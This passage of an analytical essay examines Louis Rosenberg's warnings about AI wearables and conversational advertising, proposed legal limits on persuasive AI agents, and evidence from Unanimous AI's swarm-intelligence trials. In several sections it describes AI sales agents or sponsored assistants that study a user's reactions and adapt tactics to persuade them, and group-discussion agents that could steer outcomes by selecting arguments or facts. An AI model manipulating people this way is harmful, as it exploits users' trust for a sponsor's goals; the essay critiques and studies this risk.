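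Rosenberg rejects the common remark that AI is just a tool. In a guest essay for VentureBeat, he defines a tool as something that takes human input and amplifies it. Steve Jobs called the personal computer a bicycle for the mind, and a cyclist stays in control of the bicycle. A mental prosthetic also influences its user, forming a feedback loop around them. With AI wearables, Rosenberg says, it won't be clear whether the user, the agent or the company is steering.

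The distinction is less clear for ordinary devices. A phone is a tool when someone uses it to make a call, but even though it isn't a wearable, it creates a feedback loop when it runs a video feed that records what they linger on and picks the next clip accordingly.

A navigation app fits his definition of a prosthetic even better. It tracks the driver, gives an instruction, detects a missed turn and gives another. Drivers in an unfamiliar city follow it almost without thinking. The driver chose the destination, so this isn't manipulation. But if the company secretly took money to send drivers past a particular burger restaurant, the same feedback loop would serve someone else's goal.

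AI glasses could combine the navigation app's constant guidance with the video feed's commercial purpose, and they would have far more information to use than either. Rosenberg is right that this gives a company more opportunity to manipulate the wearer. Whether the company does so depends on who sets the goal and whether the wearer knows about it. Calling the glasses "prosthetic" doesn't settle either point.

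### A family dinner and a book-length argument

*Privacy Lost*, a short film from 2023, dramatises the problem for policymakers. A husband, wife and son sit in a restaurant wearing AI glasses, and each sees a different-looking server. The server reads their expressions and persuades each of them to order more. The film clearly illustrates a virtual spokesperson, but it is fiction, so it isn't evidence that real systems can read expressions this well. Rosenberg concedes in his chapter that selling people extra food is no threat to society, but he worries about propagandists using the same methods.

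*Our Next Reality* (2024), which Rosenberg wrote with Graylin, then a vice-president at the headset maker HTC, is a debate over 13 questions about AI and virtual worlds. In the interview, Rosenberg argued that people filling in a form know they are handing over information and may be careful, but that they will tell a friendly virtual car salesperson much more without thinking about the database behind it.

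Graylin agreed that manipulation was a major problem that would arrive quickly, but he was more willing to give up privacy for a more useful assistant. He said people had already lost most of their privacy, and he wanted his own glasses to watch and listen all the time so their advice would be relevant. Bye, who was interviewing them, objected that everyone near the wearer would also lose privacy without agreeing to it. Graylin replied that people could grant permission for particular situations, and described a university system that records only the person the wearer is talking to.

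Graylin's trade is reasonable if the glasses serve the wearer's interests. It looks much worse if the assistant with access to everything about the wearer also has a sponsor, and Graylin's answer about permissions doesn't address that problem.

### What had arrived by late 2026

In 1993, Rosenberg expected augmented reality to be everywhere within about ten years. He later told Bye he was "off by a factor of three". His chapter suggests that augmented reality devices could replace the phone within five years.

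Glasses with an AI assistant, cameras and microphones are now an ordinary consumer product. Meta's Ray-Ban Display, which went on sale in September 2025, shows a small image in one lens, but by Rosenberg's definition this annotates the wearer's view and doesn't augment reality. He credits Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 with true augmented reality. These headsets show the wearer a camera feed, which software can alter freely, whereas clear lenses that only add light can't hide a homeless encampment. For now, the coffeehouse couple scenario would require the customer to wear a headset.

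Conversational advertising arrived sooner, and on phones. OpenAI put adverts into ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the totals at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

The closest thing to a virtual spokesperson is the "Sponsored Agent", which OpenAI began testing in September. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks an advert can start a conversation with one of these agents, which works for a business. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier conversations.

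This is much milder than the assistant Rosenberg fears, which quietly switches from helping its user to selling to them. Still, some parts of the feedback loop are in place. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several turns of conversation, runs an auction and places the advert. OpenAI is also introducing a feature that fits an advert's wording to the conversation, according to 최, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced better tools for measuring what the adverts achieve. None of this amounts to an agent that studies a reluctant customer and changes tactics until they buy.

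Companies have a commercial reason not to go that far. Schneier and Sanders, in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, argue that AI companies will need to build trust if they want people to keep paying for subscriptions. This incentive gives less protection to people on the free version, whose attention the company sells.

### Rosenberg's own advertising machine

Rosenberg had tried to patent a version of this business two decades earlier, filing a provisional application in June 2005 and a full one in March 2006 for his company Outland Research. In *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising*, Rosenberg (2006) complained that viewers leave the room or fast-forward through commercials, so sponsors can't tell whether anyone saw them, and he proposed paying people to talk to the advert.

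The main claim covers a method in which an automated agent promotes something in conversation and asks the user questions. The system assesses how fully the user takes part and awards units they can exchange for a reward, such as a film or music. Other claims cover ways of measuring participation, including the number of words the user speaks, the questions they ask and their facial expressions.

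The description of the invention goes further than the claims. It suggests the system could detect when a user spends longer with a character who has a certain look, accent or "conversing strategy", record this in the user's profile and use that trait more often. An elderly man from rural Texas might get a slow-talking male agent with a Texas accent. One of the products is a car, as in the coffeehouse example.

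The 2006 system differs from the coffeehouse in important ways. Its users know they are talking to an advert, can see how much they have earned in some versions, and can leave by saying "End Conversation". It measures their attention but doesn't check whether it has changed their minds. However, it stores a record of what works on each person, which is one of the things Rosenberg now wants to ban. He is entitled to change his mind, and the filing is useful evidence for his current view because it shows an engineer reaching much of the design while trying to solve an ordinary business problem, with no wish to deceive anyone.

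### The proposed rules and existing law

The chapter proposes these rules:

1. AI agents may not use real-time feedback loops to optimise their persuasive effect on a user.
2. Platforms may track behaviour to run the device but may not keep the data, and the law should limit how they track and use emotions.
3. Virtual spokespeople must look different from real staff, announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor.
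4. Promotional objects must be visibly distinct, for example by glowing or shimmering.
5. Agents may not copy a user's face, voice, gestures or way of speaking.

In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg also suggests banning records of which styles and tactics work on each person. Existing law covers some of the rules he proposes, but most of it was not written with augmented reality in mind.

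| Proposed rule | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasive loops | The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | No general ban; California forbids bots that deceive people about being bots to win a sale or a vote |
| Limits on behavioural and emotional data | Data protection law lets people refuse profiling for direct marketing; the AI Act bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions | Varies by state; Illinois requires written consent before companies collect face geometry or voiceprints |
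| Disclosure of sponsors | Consumer law requires traders to make their commercial purpose clear | Federal law forbids deceptive adverts; Utah requires mental health chatbots to label adverts and disclose sponsorship |
| Marking of promotional objects | The AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, which can include fake objects and places | New York requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers |
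| No copying of a user's features | No specific ban, though data protection law applies | No specific ban, though Illinois's consent rule may apply |

In an article for CEPA, a policy institute, Rosenberg complained that the AI Act never directly mentions conversational AI. The Act does regulate chatbots, as AI systems meant to interact directly with people. But the specific duty it imposes on them is to make clear that they are AI, which doesn't help people who already know they are talking to one.

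The ban on manipulation is closer to what Rosenberg wants. It applies whether manipulation is the system's objective or only its effect, and the Act's explanatory text names virtual reality as a technology that could make manipulation easier. The same text says that common, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative, so a sponsored agent that talked someone into a slightly more expensive car would probably be legal.

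The rules on emotion recognition also have a gap. Outside workplaces and education, companies must generally tell people when they use it, but the Act defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A chatbot that infers from someone's typed messages that they are lonely falls outside the definition.

Recent American chatbot laws deal mainly with companionship and self-harm. California and New York require companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both states exclude bots that businesses use only for customer service, so these laws wouldn't cover a virtual car salesperson. Utah's law on mental health chatbots is much closer to Rosenberg's proposals. It requires labels and generally bars companies from choosing or tailoring adverts based on what a person tells the chatbot.

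Rosenberg (2026) goes further than the chapter in a January essay for a study of human resilience. He says agents should not use closed loops to talk people into anything they didn't explicitly ask for help with. Even when people do ask, he would allow such loops only for medical, health and educational purposes, case by case and with the user's consent. He would require agents to disclose sponsored content, but thinks it would be "even better" to outlaw conversational advertising entirely.

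That last proposal is hard to reconcile with his concession about the restaurant. If selling people more food is harmless to society, the case for banning every labelled sales agent has to depend on the few that would do real damage. A narrower ban on hidden sponsors would cover the coffeehouse and still allow Sponsored Agents.

### What would count as a persuasive loop?

Speakers adapt to each other in every useful conversation, as a good maths tutor does with a student. A law that banned agents from adapting to users would ban chatbots, so regulators would need to look at what a company trains or instructs the agent to achieve, or rewards it for achieving. Rewarding the agent for each completed sale would be good evidence of a persuasive loop.

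The term "real-time" also leaves a large loophole. A company could give its agent a fixed sales script, then rewrite it each week based on what sold best. No single conversation would contain a forbidden adjustment, but the company would still be learning how to overcome customers' resistance. Rosenberg's proposed ban on storing what works on each person wouldn't prevent this either if the company kept only averages.

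Intent is difficult to prove, though internal instructions and sales targets would help. The EU's test avoids some of this problem by taking effects into account. Regulators could measure effects by randomly assigning users to a sales agent or a neutral one and comparing what they bought. This would show whether the sales agent changed behaviour across the group, but not which customers would have decided differently or whether any suffered significant harm.

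In the United States, a ban would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Courts let the government restrict truthful advertising only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. They protect political persuasion even more strongly. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of doctors' prescribing records in marketing. The companies used those records to tailor their sales pitches to each doctor, which is close to what Rosenberg wants to stop. Disclosure rules would be much easier to defend, since courts generally accept requirements to state plain facts about an advert.

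Rosenberg's exception for coaching that people want would allow an agent that helps someone stop smoking or learn algebra. It would apparently forbid one that helps them stick to a budget, even if they asked for it, because budgeting is neither health nor education. Yet a "wellness" coach that sells its sponsor's supplements might qualify. The user's explicit request is a more useful test than the list of approved subjects, provided that the agent may not also pursue a sponsor's goal.

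### Keeping human weaknesses out of the training data

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes "datarails", legal limits on what developers may put into training data. He would exclude neuroscience and behavioural economics, including research on loss aversion, herd behaviour and how framing changes people's choices. Limited exceptions could cover medical research and specialised educational tools.

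He argues that companies can't anticipate every harmful output, but they can inspect a dataset before using it. Governments could demand documentation, examine random samples and pay hackers to find forbidden knowledge in finished models. This would avoid Rosenberg's problem of deciding which conversations count as manipulation.

Skladany acknowledges, as a future possibility, that AI might discover human weaknesses from the way people talk to each other, but this seems much more immediate. Novels, sales pitches and family arguments are full of guilt, flattery and false urgency, and no filter could remove them all without removing most of what people write. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model needed only records of conversations, not a textbook on loss aversion, and datarails wouldn't remove the factual claims their AI mostly relied on.

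The exclusion would also make chatbots less helpful to users, since someone who asks whether a timeshare salesman is playing tricks on them needs a chatbot that can recognize those tricks.

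## Swarm intelligence, Rosenberg's alternative to machine superintelligence

Rosenberg proposes both rules to restrain AI and an alternative to it. His company, Unanimous AI, models its online swarms on how bees choose a nest site. He aims to create "collective superintelligence", meaning a group that outperforms every one of its members.

In a 2023 essay for VentureBeat, Rosenberg wrote that efforts to train human values into AI could create a false sense of security, because nobody can predict whether they will keep working. He argued that AI developers should also try to amplify people instead of replacing them, and that a superintelligence made of people would have human values "inherent at every level". In *Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg (2025) also worries that once managers believe AI agents know more than their staff, they may let the agents make decisions that call for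 human values as well as knowledge. Managers would have less reason to do this if a group of people could keep up with the agents.

### Would a group of people keep human values?

A swarm intelligence would keep the values of the people in it, but that does not guarantee it would act well. Majorities have supported slavery and segregation, and mobs have done things that few of their members would have done alone. The economist Glen Weyl argued in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. If states and armies count as part of that system, being made up of people has not prevented it from doing harm.

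Bees have an advantage here. Every bee in a swarm will live in the nest it chooses, whereas human groups often make decisions for people outside the room. A swarm of managers could agree with great conviction to cut the night shift's pay. (Even bees throw their drones out to die in autumn.)

Discussion can also make like-minded people more extreme. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. After the discussions, most groups held more extreme views than their members had held before.

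Rosenberg's claim is stronger as a comparison with machine superintelligence. A group of people is unlikely to have goals as foreign as those he fears in his arrival mind paradox, and its members can object or leave. These differences offer some protection against an alien mind, but they don't prevent ordinary human cruelty.

### Pulling a puck together

Artificial swarm intelligence, his first method, uses no words. Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, describe how it works:

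1. Everyone logs on separately and sees the same question, with a puck in the middle of the screen and possible answers around it.
2. Each person uses a small magnet to pull the puck towards an answer, and can change their pull at any moment.
3. Software infers each person's conviction from how their magnet moves compared with everyone else's, and uses this to decide how much their pull counts.
4. The puck moves, and people respond by holding firm, pulling differently or switching to another answer.
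5. This continues until the puck reaches an answer, usually within a minute.

| Method | When people give their view | What they see of other views | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Once | Usually nothing | The most popular option |
| Average | Once | Usually nothing | The mean of the estimates |
| Prediction market | One trade after another | The current price | The price at which people will bet |
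| Swarm | Continuously, all together | The puck's movement | Everyone's pull, adjusted for conviction |

Averaging people's estimates works because their errors partly cancel out. If each of *n* people has an error variance of σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Averaging 25 estimates reduces the variance to σ²/25 if the errors are independent, but if their correlation is 0.2, the variance can't fall below σ²/5 however large the crowd.

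People in a swarm can see which way the others are pulling, so their errors may become more alike. For the method to work, this exchange has to improve the group's answers more than the loss of independence worsens them, and only experiments can show whether it does.

Rosenberg makes a similar complaint about prediction markets, arguing that each trade influences the next and creates momentum (Unanimous AI press release, 2026). In his chapter, he supports this with an experiment on online forums, in which a random first upvote distorted final ratings by 25%. But a trader who thinks the price has gone too far can profit by betting against it, and upvoters have no such incentive to resist the herd.

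### The Kentucky Derby and the World Cup

In 2016, TechRepublic journalist Hope Reese challenged Unanimous AI to predict the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby in order, a bet known as a superfecta. The swarm was made up of 20 knowledgeable racing fans, according to Digital Trends. Unanimous AI's *Swarm Intelligence Nails Kentucky Derby Superfecta, turns $20 into $11,000* explains that the swarm replaced one of its picks after the organisers announced the starting positions. All four horses finished in the predicted order, at odds of about 540 to 1. Reese is often said to have won $11,000, but according to Unanimous AI's *UNU wins again…*, the company's own team won that money from a $20 bet, while Reese turned $1 into $542.

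Rosenberg concedes some luck but insists that beating those odds "was not random chance". Someone guessing the first four of the 20 horses in order would have had one chance in 116,280. But American racetracks share the betting pool among the winners, so a payout of 540 to 1 means that many bettors without a swarm had picked the same four horses in the same order, together betting more than $1 of every $1,000 in the pool.

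The company tried to predict the Derby again in 2017 and failed, as Morris (2017) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Fails on Kentucky Derby Predictions*. Two predictions are too few to separate skill from luck, especially when the successful one is famous because it succeeded.

The same caution applies to a newer success. In June 2026, Unanimous AI (2026) had 44 football fans and 11 AI agents debate the World Cup for 40 minutes. They picked Spain to win and France, Argentina and England to fill the other top four places. Both predictions were correct, according to Brut's *Spain Win FIFA World Cup 2026 After Extra-Time Victory Over Argentina* (2026). But the betting markets already favoured Spain and France, and Digital Today (2026) reported that four of seven AI models had also picked Spain. In Fortune (2026), a university team that forecasts World Cups gave a more helpful account of its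 record, listing the tournaments its favourites had lost along with the one it got right.

### Thirteen radiologists and fifty X-rays

Patel and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared the swarm with other ways of combining the same people's opinions. Thirteen radiologists from Stanford and Duke, in groups of seven and six, looked at 50 chest X-rays, 20 of which showed pneumonia. They estimated the probability of pneumonia first alone, then as a swarm.

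| Method | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Average individual radiologist | 76% |
| Majority vote | 80% |
| Average of the radiologists' estimates | 80% |
| Swarm | 84% |
| CheXNet, an AI model | 70% |
| CheXMax, the same model retrained on better data | 82% |
| CheXMax, with the swarm deciding uncertain cases | 91% |

Rosenberg's chapter describes this as a 33% reduction in errors, from the average individual's 24% to the swarm's 16%. Averaging the doctors' estimates is a fairer baseline, since it also uses the whole group and takes almost no extra effort. In each group, the swarm's advantage over the averaged estimates was two X-rays out of 50. Some of that advantage could come from looking at each X-ray a second time, because the radiologists always worked alone first.

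Combining the swarm with AI produced a more impressive result. CheXMax caught more of the pneumonia cases and the swarm raised fewer false alarms, so sending the model's 20 least certain cases to the swarm helped. Patel and colleagues tested this cut-off only on the same 50 X-rays, although several other cut-offs also worked.

### From a puck to a conversation

A puck can't give reasons or suggest an answer that isn't on the screen. Conversational swarm intelligence, which the company introduced in 2023 and also calls Hyperchat AI, lets people talk. Conversation works best among about four to seven people, so the system has to connect many small conversations. Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, describe the process:

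1. The software divides the group into rooms of four or five people and adds an AI agent, called a conversational surrogate, to each.
2. The agent follows its room's conversation and picks out predictions, the reasons for them and how confident people seem.
3. A central program keeps track of which arguments each room has heard and which way the room is leaning. It selects an argument from elsewhere that is new to the room and will challenge its members most.
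4. The room's agent makes that argument in natural language, as if it were another member of the group.
5. A language model estimates from each person's messages how strongly they support each option, and the program combines the estimates.

To forecast basketball games, people chose one of two teams and one of two levels of confidence. The group's forecast was *F* = −2*a* − *b* + *c* + 2*d*, where *a* and *b* are the shares of support for team A with high and low confidence, and *c* and *d* are the shares for team B with low and high confidence. If those shares are 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%, *F* is −0.5, so the group picks team A.

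The structure limits the influence of loud participants, who can dominate only their own room. But the choices of people who express certainty and argue well get more weight, so someone who bluffs fluently may count for more than a hesitant expert.

### A group IQ of 128

In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) gave groups of about 35 people an IQ test of visual pattern puzzles, with four minutes for each. The groups got 80.5% right, while people taking the test alone averaged 45.7%, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points. This gives the groups an IQ of 100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7)/18.6, or 128. None of the 35 people who took the test alone did as well as the average group, which is the best evidence so far of a conversational swarm beating individuals.

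The researchers also simulated a vote by drawing random sets of solo answers, taking the most popular answer in each small subgroup and then the most popular across subgroups. This scored 64.1%, or an IQ of 115. The researchers treat the gap as evidence that the AI agents helped, but the simulated vote also lacked conversation. Ordinary conversation could explain much of the gap, because someone who spots the pattern in a puzzle can show it to the others. Running the same rooms without agents would show how much the agents contributed.

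An earlier test had a similar problem. About 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar, first alone and then in a conversational swarm. The swarm's estimate was 12% off, compared with 25% for the average of the solo estimates, but the test used only one jar, and the swarm estimate was the participants' second try.

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (2025), Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues had groups of about 24 fans predict baseball games. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), Schumann, Bader and colleagues tested Scout, an agent that searches the web and joins the conversation without being asked.

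| Trial | Correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball winners, 2025 (59 games) | 58% | About 55% implied by betting odds |
| Basketball, 2025–26 (50 games) | 62% | 50% expected by chance (*p* = 0.059) |
| Baseball winners with Scout, 2026 | 76.4% | 60.0% without Scout (*p* = 0.050) |
| Baseball run totals with Scout, 2026 | 41.2% | 44.9% without Scout |

The 2025 paper emphasises the 27 games on which the groups were most confident, where they were right 78% of the time. On the other 32, they were right 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Schumann and colleagues suggest betting against a group that is unsure, but they had this idea after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new games.

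The basketball forecasts were against the spread, a handicap that gives each team a roughly even chance. Unanimous AI says in *We’ve Been Busy* (2026) that the groups beat the prediction market Polymarket by a statistically significant margin. The paper doesn't support this. The researchers removed the quarter of games with the least conversation, which raised the groups' accuracy to 68.4%, compared with 54.8% for Polymarket. Even then, *p* was 0.062, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Polymarket is also an odd baseline, because a bet on either team cost about 50 cents on the dollar, which implies roughly even odds. The researchers counted whichever team attracted more contracts as the market's pick.

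The Scout trial has the best design, since the researchers randomly chose which rooms got the agent and swapped them after every question. Scout improved predictions of winners but not of run totals. Because several rooms predicted each game, the 58 forecasts of winners in each condition are less informative than forecasts of 58 separate games would be.

Most of these groups also fall short of Rosenberg's own standard for superintelligence, though their results are respectable. The basketball groups beat 36 of the 43 people who took part regularly. The fantasy football groups in Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues' *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (2024) beat 66% of people who answered a survey, and so lost to about a third of them.

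Unanimous AI staff co-wrote every study of the swarm methods described so far. Stanford radiologists led the X-ray study and Carnegie Mellon researchers worked on several others, which adds some credibility, but the company sells the method and supplies the software that scores the conversations. The closest thing to an outside test is a 2023 study by Rutwik Shah and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, who used the puck method to grade knee scans. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the reference diagnosis and 1 is perfect agreement, three radiologists scored 0.34 as a swarm and 0.11 by majority vote. The result is encouraging, but the study involved very few doctors and didn't test conversational swarms. No independent group seems to have replicated the IQ or sports results.

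### Politically divided groups

In his chapter, Rosenberg credits swarms with finding "socially optimal solutions" to politically charged questions. One study he cites, which he published in 2020 with Gregg Willcox and two colleagues, compared ways for divided groups to rank policy goals. Group members found the swarm's ranking 9.6% more satisfactory than one produced by majority vote, and people outside the group found it 6.5% more satisfactory.

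But the researchers also tried a Borda count, in which people rank the options and each rank earns points, and this often beat majority voting too. Much of the benefit may therefore come from counting second and third choices, which a group can do on paper. People can also be satisfied with a compromise without becoming less hostile to the other side.

*Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) reports an easier political test of the conversational method, with 81 American voters from a single party. They settled on a preferred candidate within six minutes and produced more than 200 reasons. With only one party present, the test can't show that the method bridges a political divide, and the Colorado experiment suggests that such a group might drift further from its opponents.

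### What people add when AI forecasts as well as they do

In the gumball test, ChatGPT's estimate was off by 42%, and Rosenberg wrote that collective intelligence might let people stay ahead of the machines. AI systems now match or beat strong human forecasters, so beating the average fan is no longer strong evidence for that idea. To support it, a human group would have to beat an AI system working alone, or the average of several. The Scout trial didn't collect forecasts from Scout alone, so we don't know whether the people improved on what the agent could have done without them.

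People can still improve on AI if their mistakes differ from the AI's. In the X-ray study, the swarm and CheXMax disagreed on 24 of 100 diagnoses, and each was right on 12. A much better model would leave less for people to correct and give them more chances to overrule it wrongly. An earlier argument for swarms, published by Singularity University, included radiologists among the professionals whose insight "should not be tossed out", but by 2025 Rosenberg was far more pessimistic about radiologists' jobs.

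The argument from values is stronger. A town can learn from an accurate forecast what will happen if it builds flats on the park, but not whether it should build them. The residents have a claim to decide because they will live with the result, even if an AI system understands the consequences better. This argument holds even if the group isn't superintelligent, but only if it includes the right people. The trials mostly used sports and puzzles, so they tested the accuracy of groups and provided little evidence about their values.

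### An agent in every room

Conversational swarms resemble the feedback loops Rosenberg wants to ban, because the system uses people's reactions to choose its next argument. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the central program selects points likely to have "maximal impact on the receiving group" and learns which are most influential.

The important difference is that nobody has told the system which answer to reach. It presents doubters and believers with each other's arguments, and its surrogates pass on only what other participants have said. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished using language to reach understanding from using it to manipulate people strategically. A surrogate does the former as long as the people running it don't care which option wins.

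An employer consulting staff about its own pay plan would care a great deal about the outcome. If the program passed on arguments for the plan slightly more often than arguments against it, it would become a tool for persuading staff with their colleagues' own words. Staff would struggle to notice the bias because each of them sees only one room.

Agents that bring in outside information can also steer a group by choosing which facts to share. Scout wrote 18% of the messages in its rooms. Its designers say it supplied evidence and not opinions, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuades people largely with factual claims. In one baseball discussion, Scout told a room that favoured Boston that San Francisco's pitcher had been playing well. The room moved towards a narrow Boston win, which was correct. It might have moved just as readily if a bookmaker had chosen the facts for its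 own benefit. In the World Cup debate, the company went further and let its agents argue for their own positions.

Read literally, Rosenberg's proposed ban on persuasive loops could apply to his own product in a business meeting. A better rule would allow the loop only if nobody rewards or instructs the system to favour an answer, and participants know which member is an AI and can trace its arguments to their source. Outsiders would also need to check that the system relayed arguments for each option equally well. The system already records what it passes between rooms, so this audit should be practical. The company should also delete its records of what sways each person, as Rosenberg would require of advertisers.

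AI can also help a group without joining its discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports a study of 391 small-group discussions. Some participants first used a chatbot that helped them think through their views without steering them. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of groups that did not reflect first, and 0.27 higher than those of groups that reflected unaided. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed.
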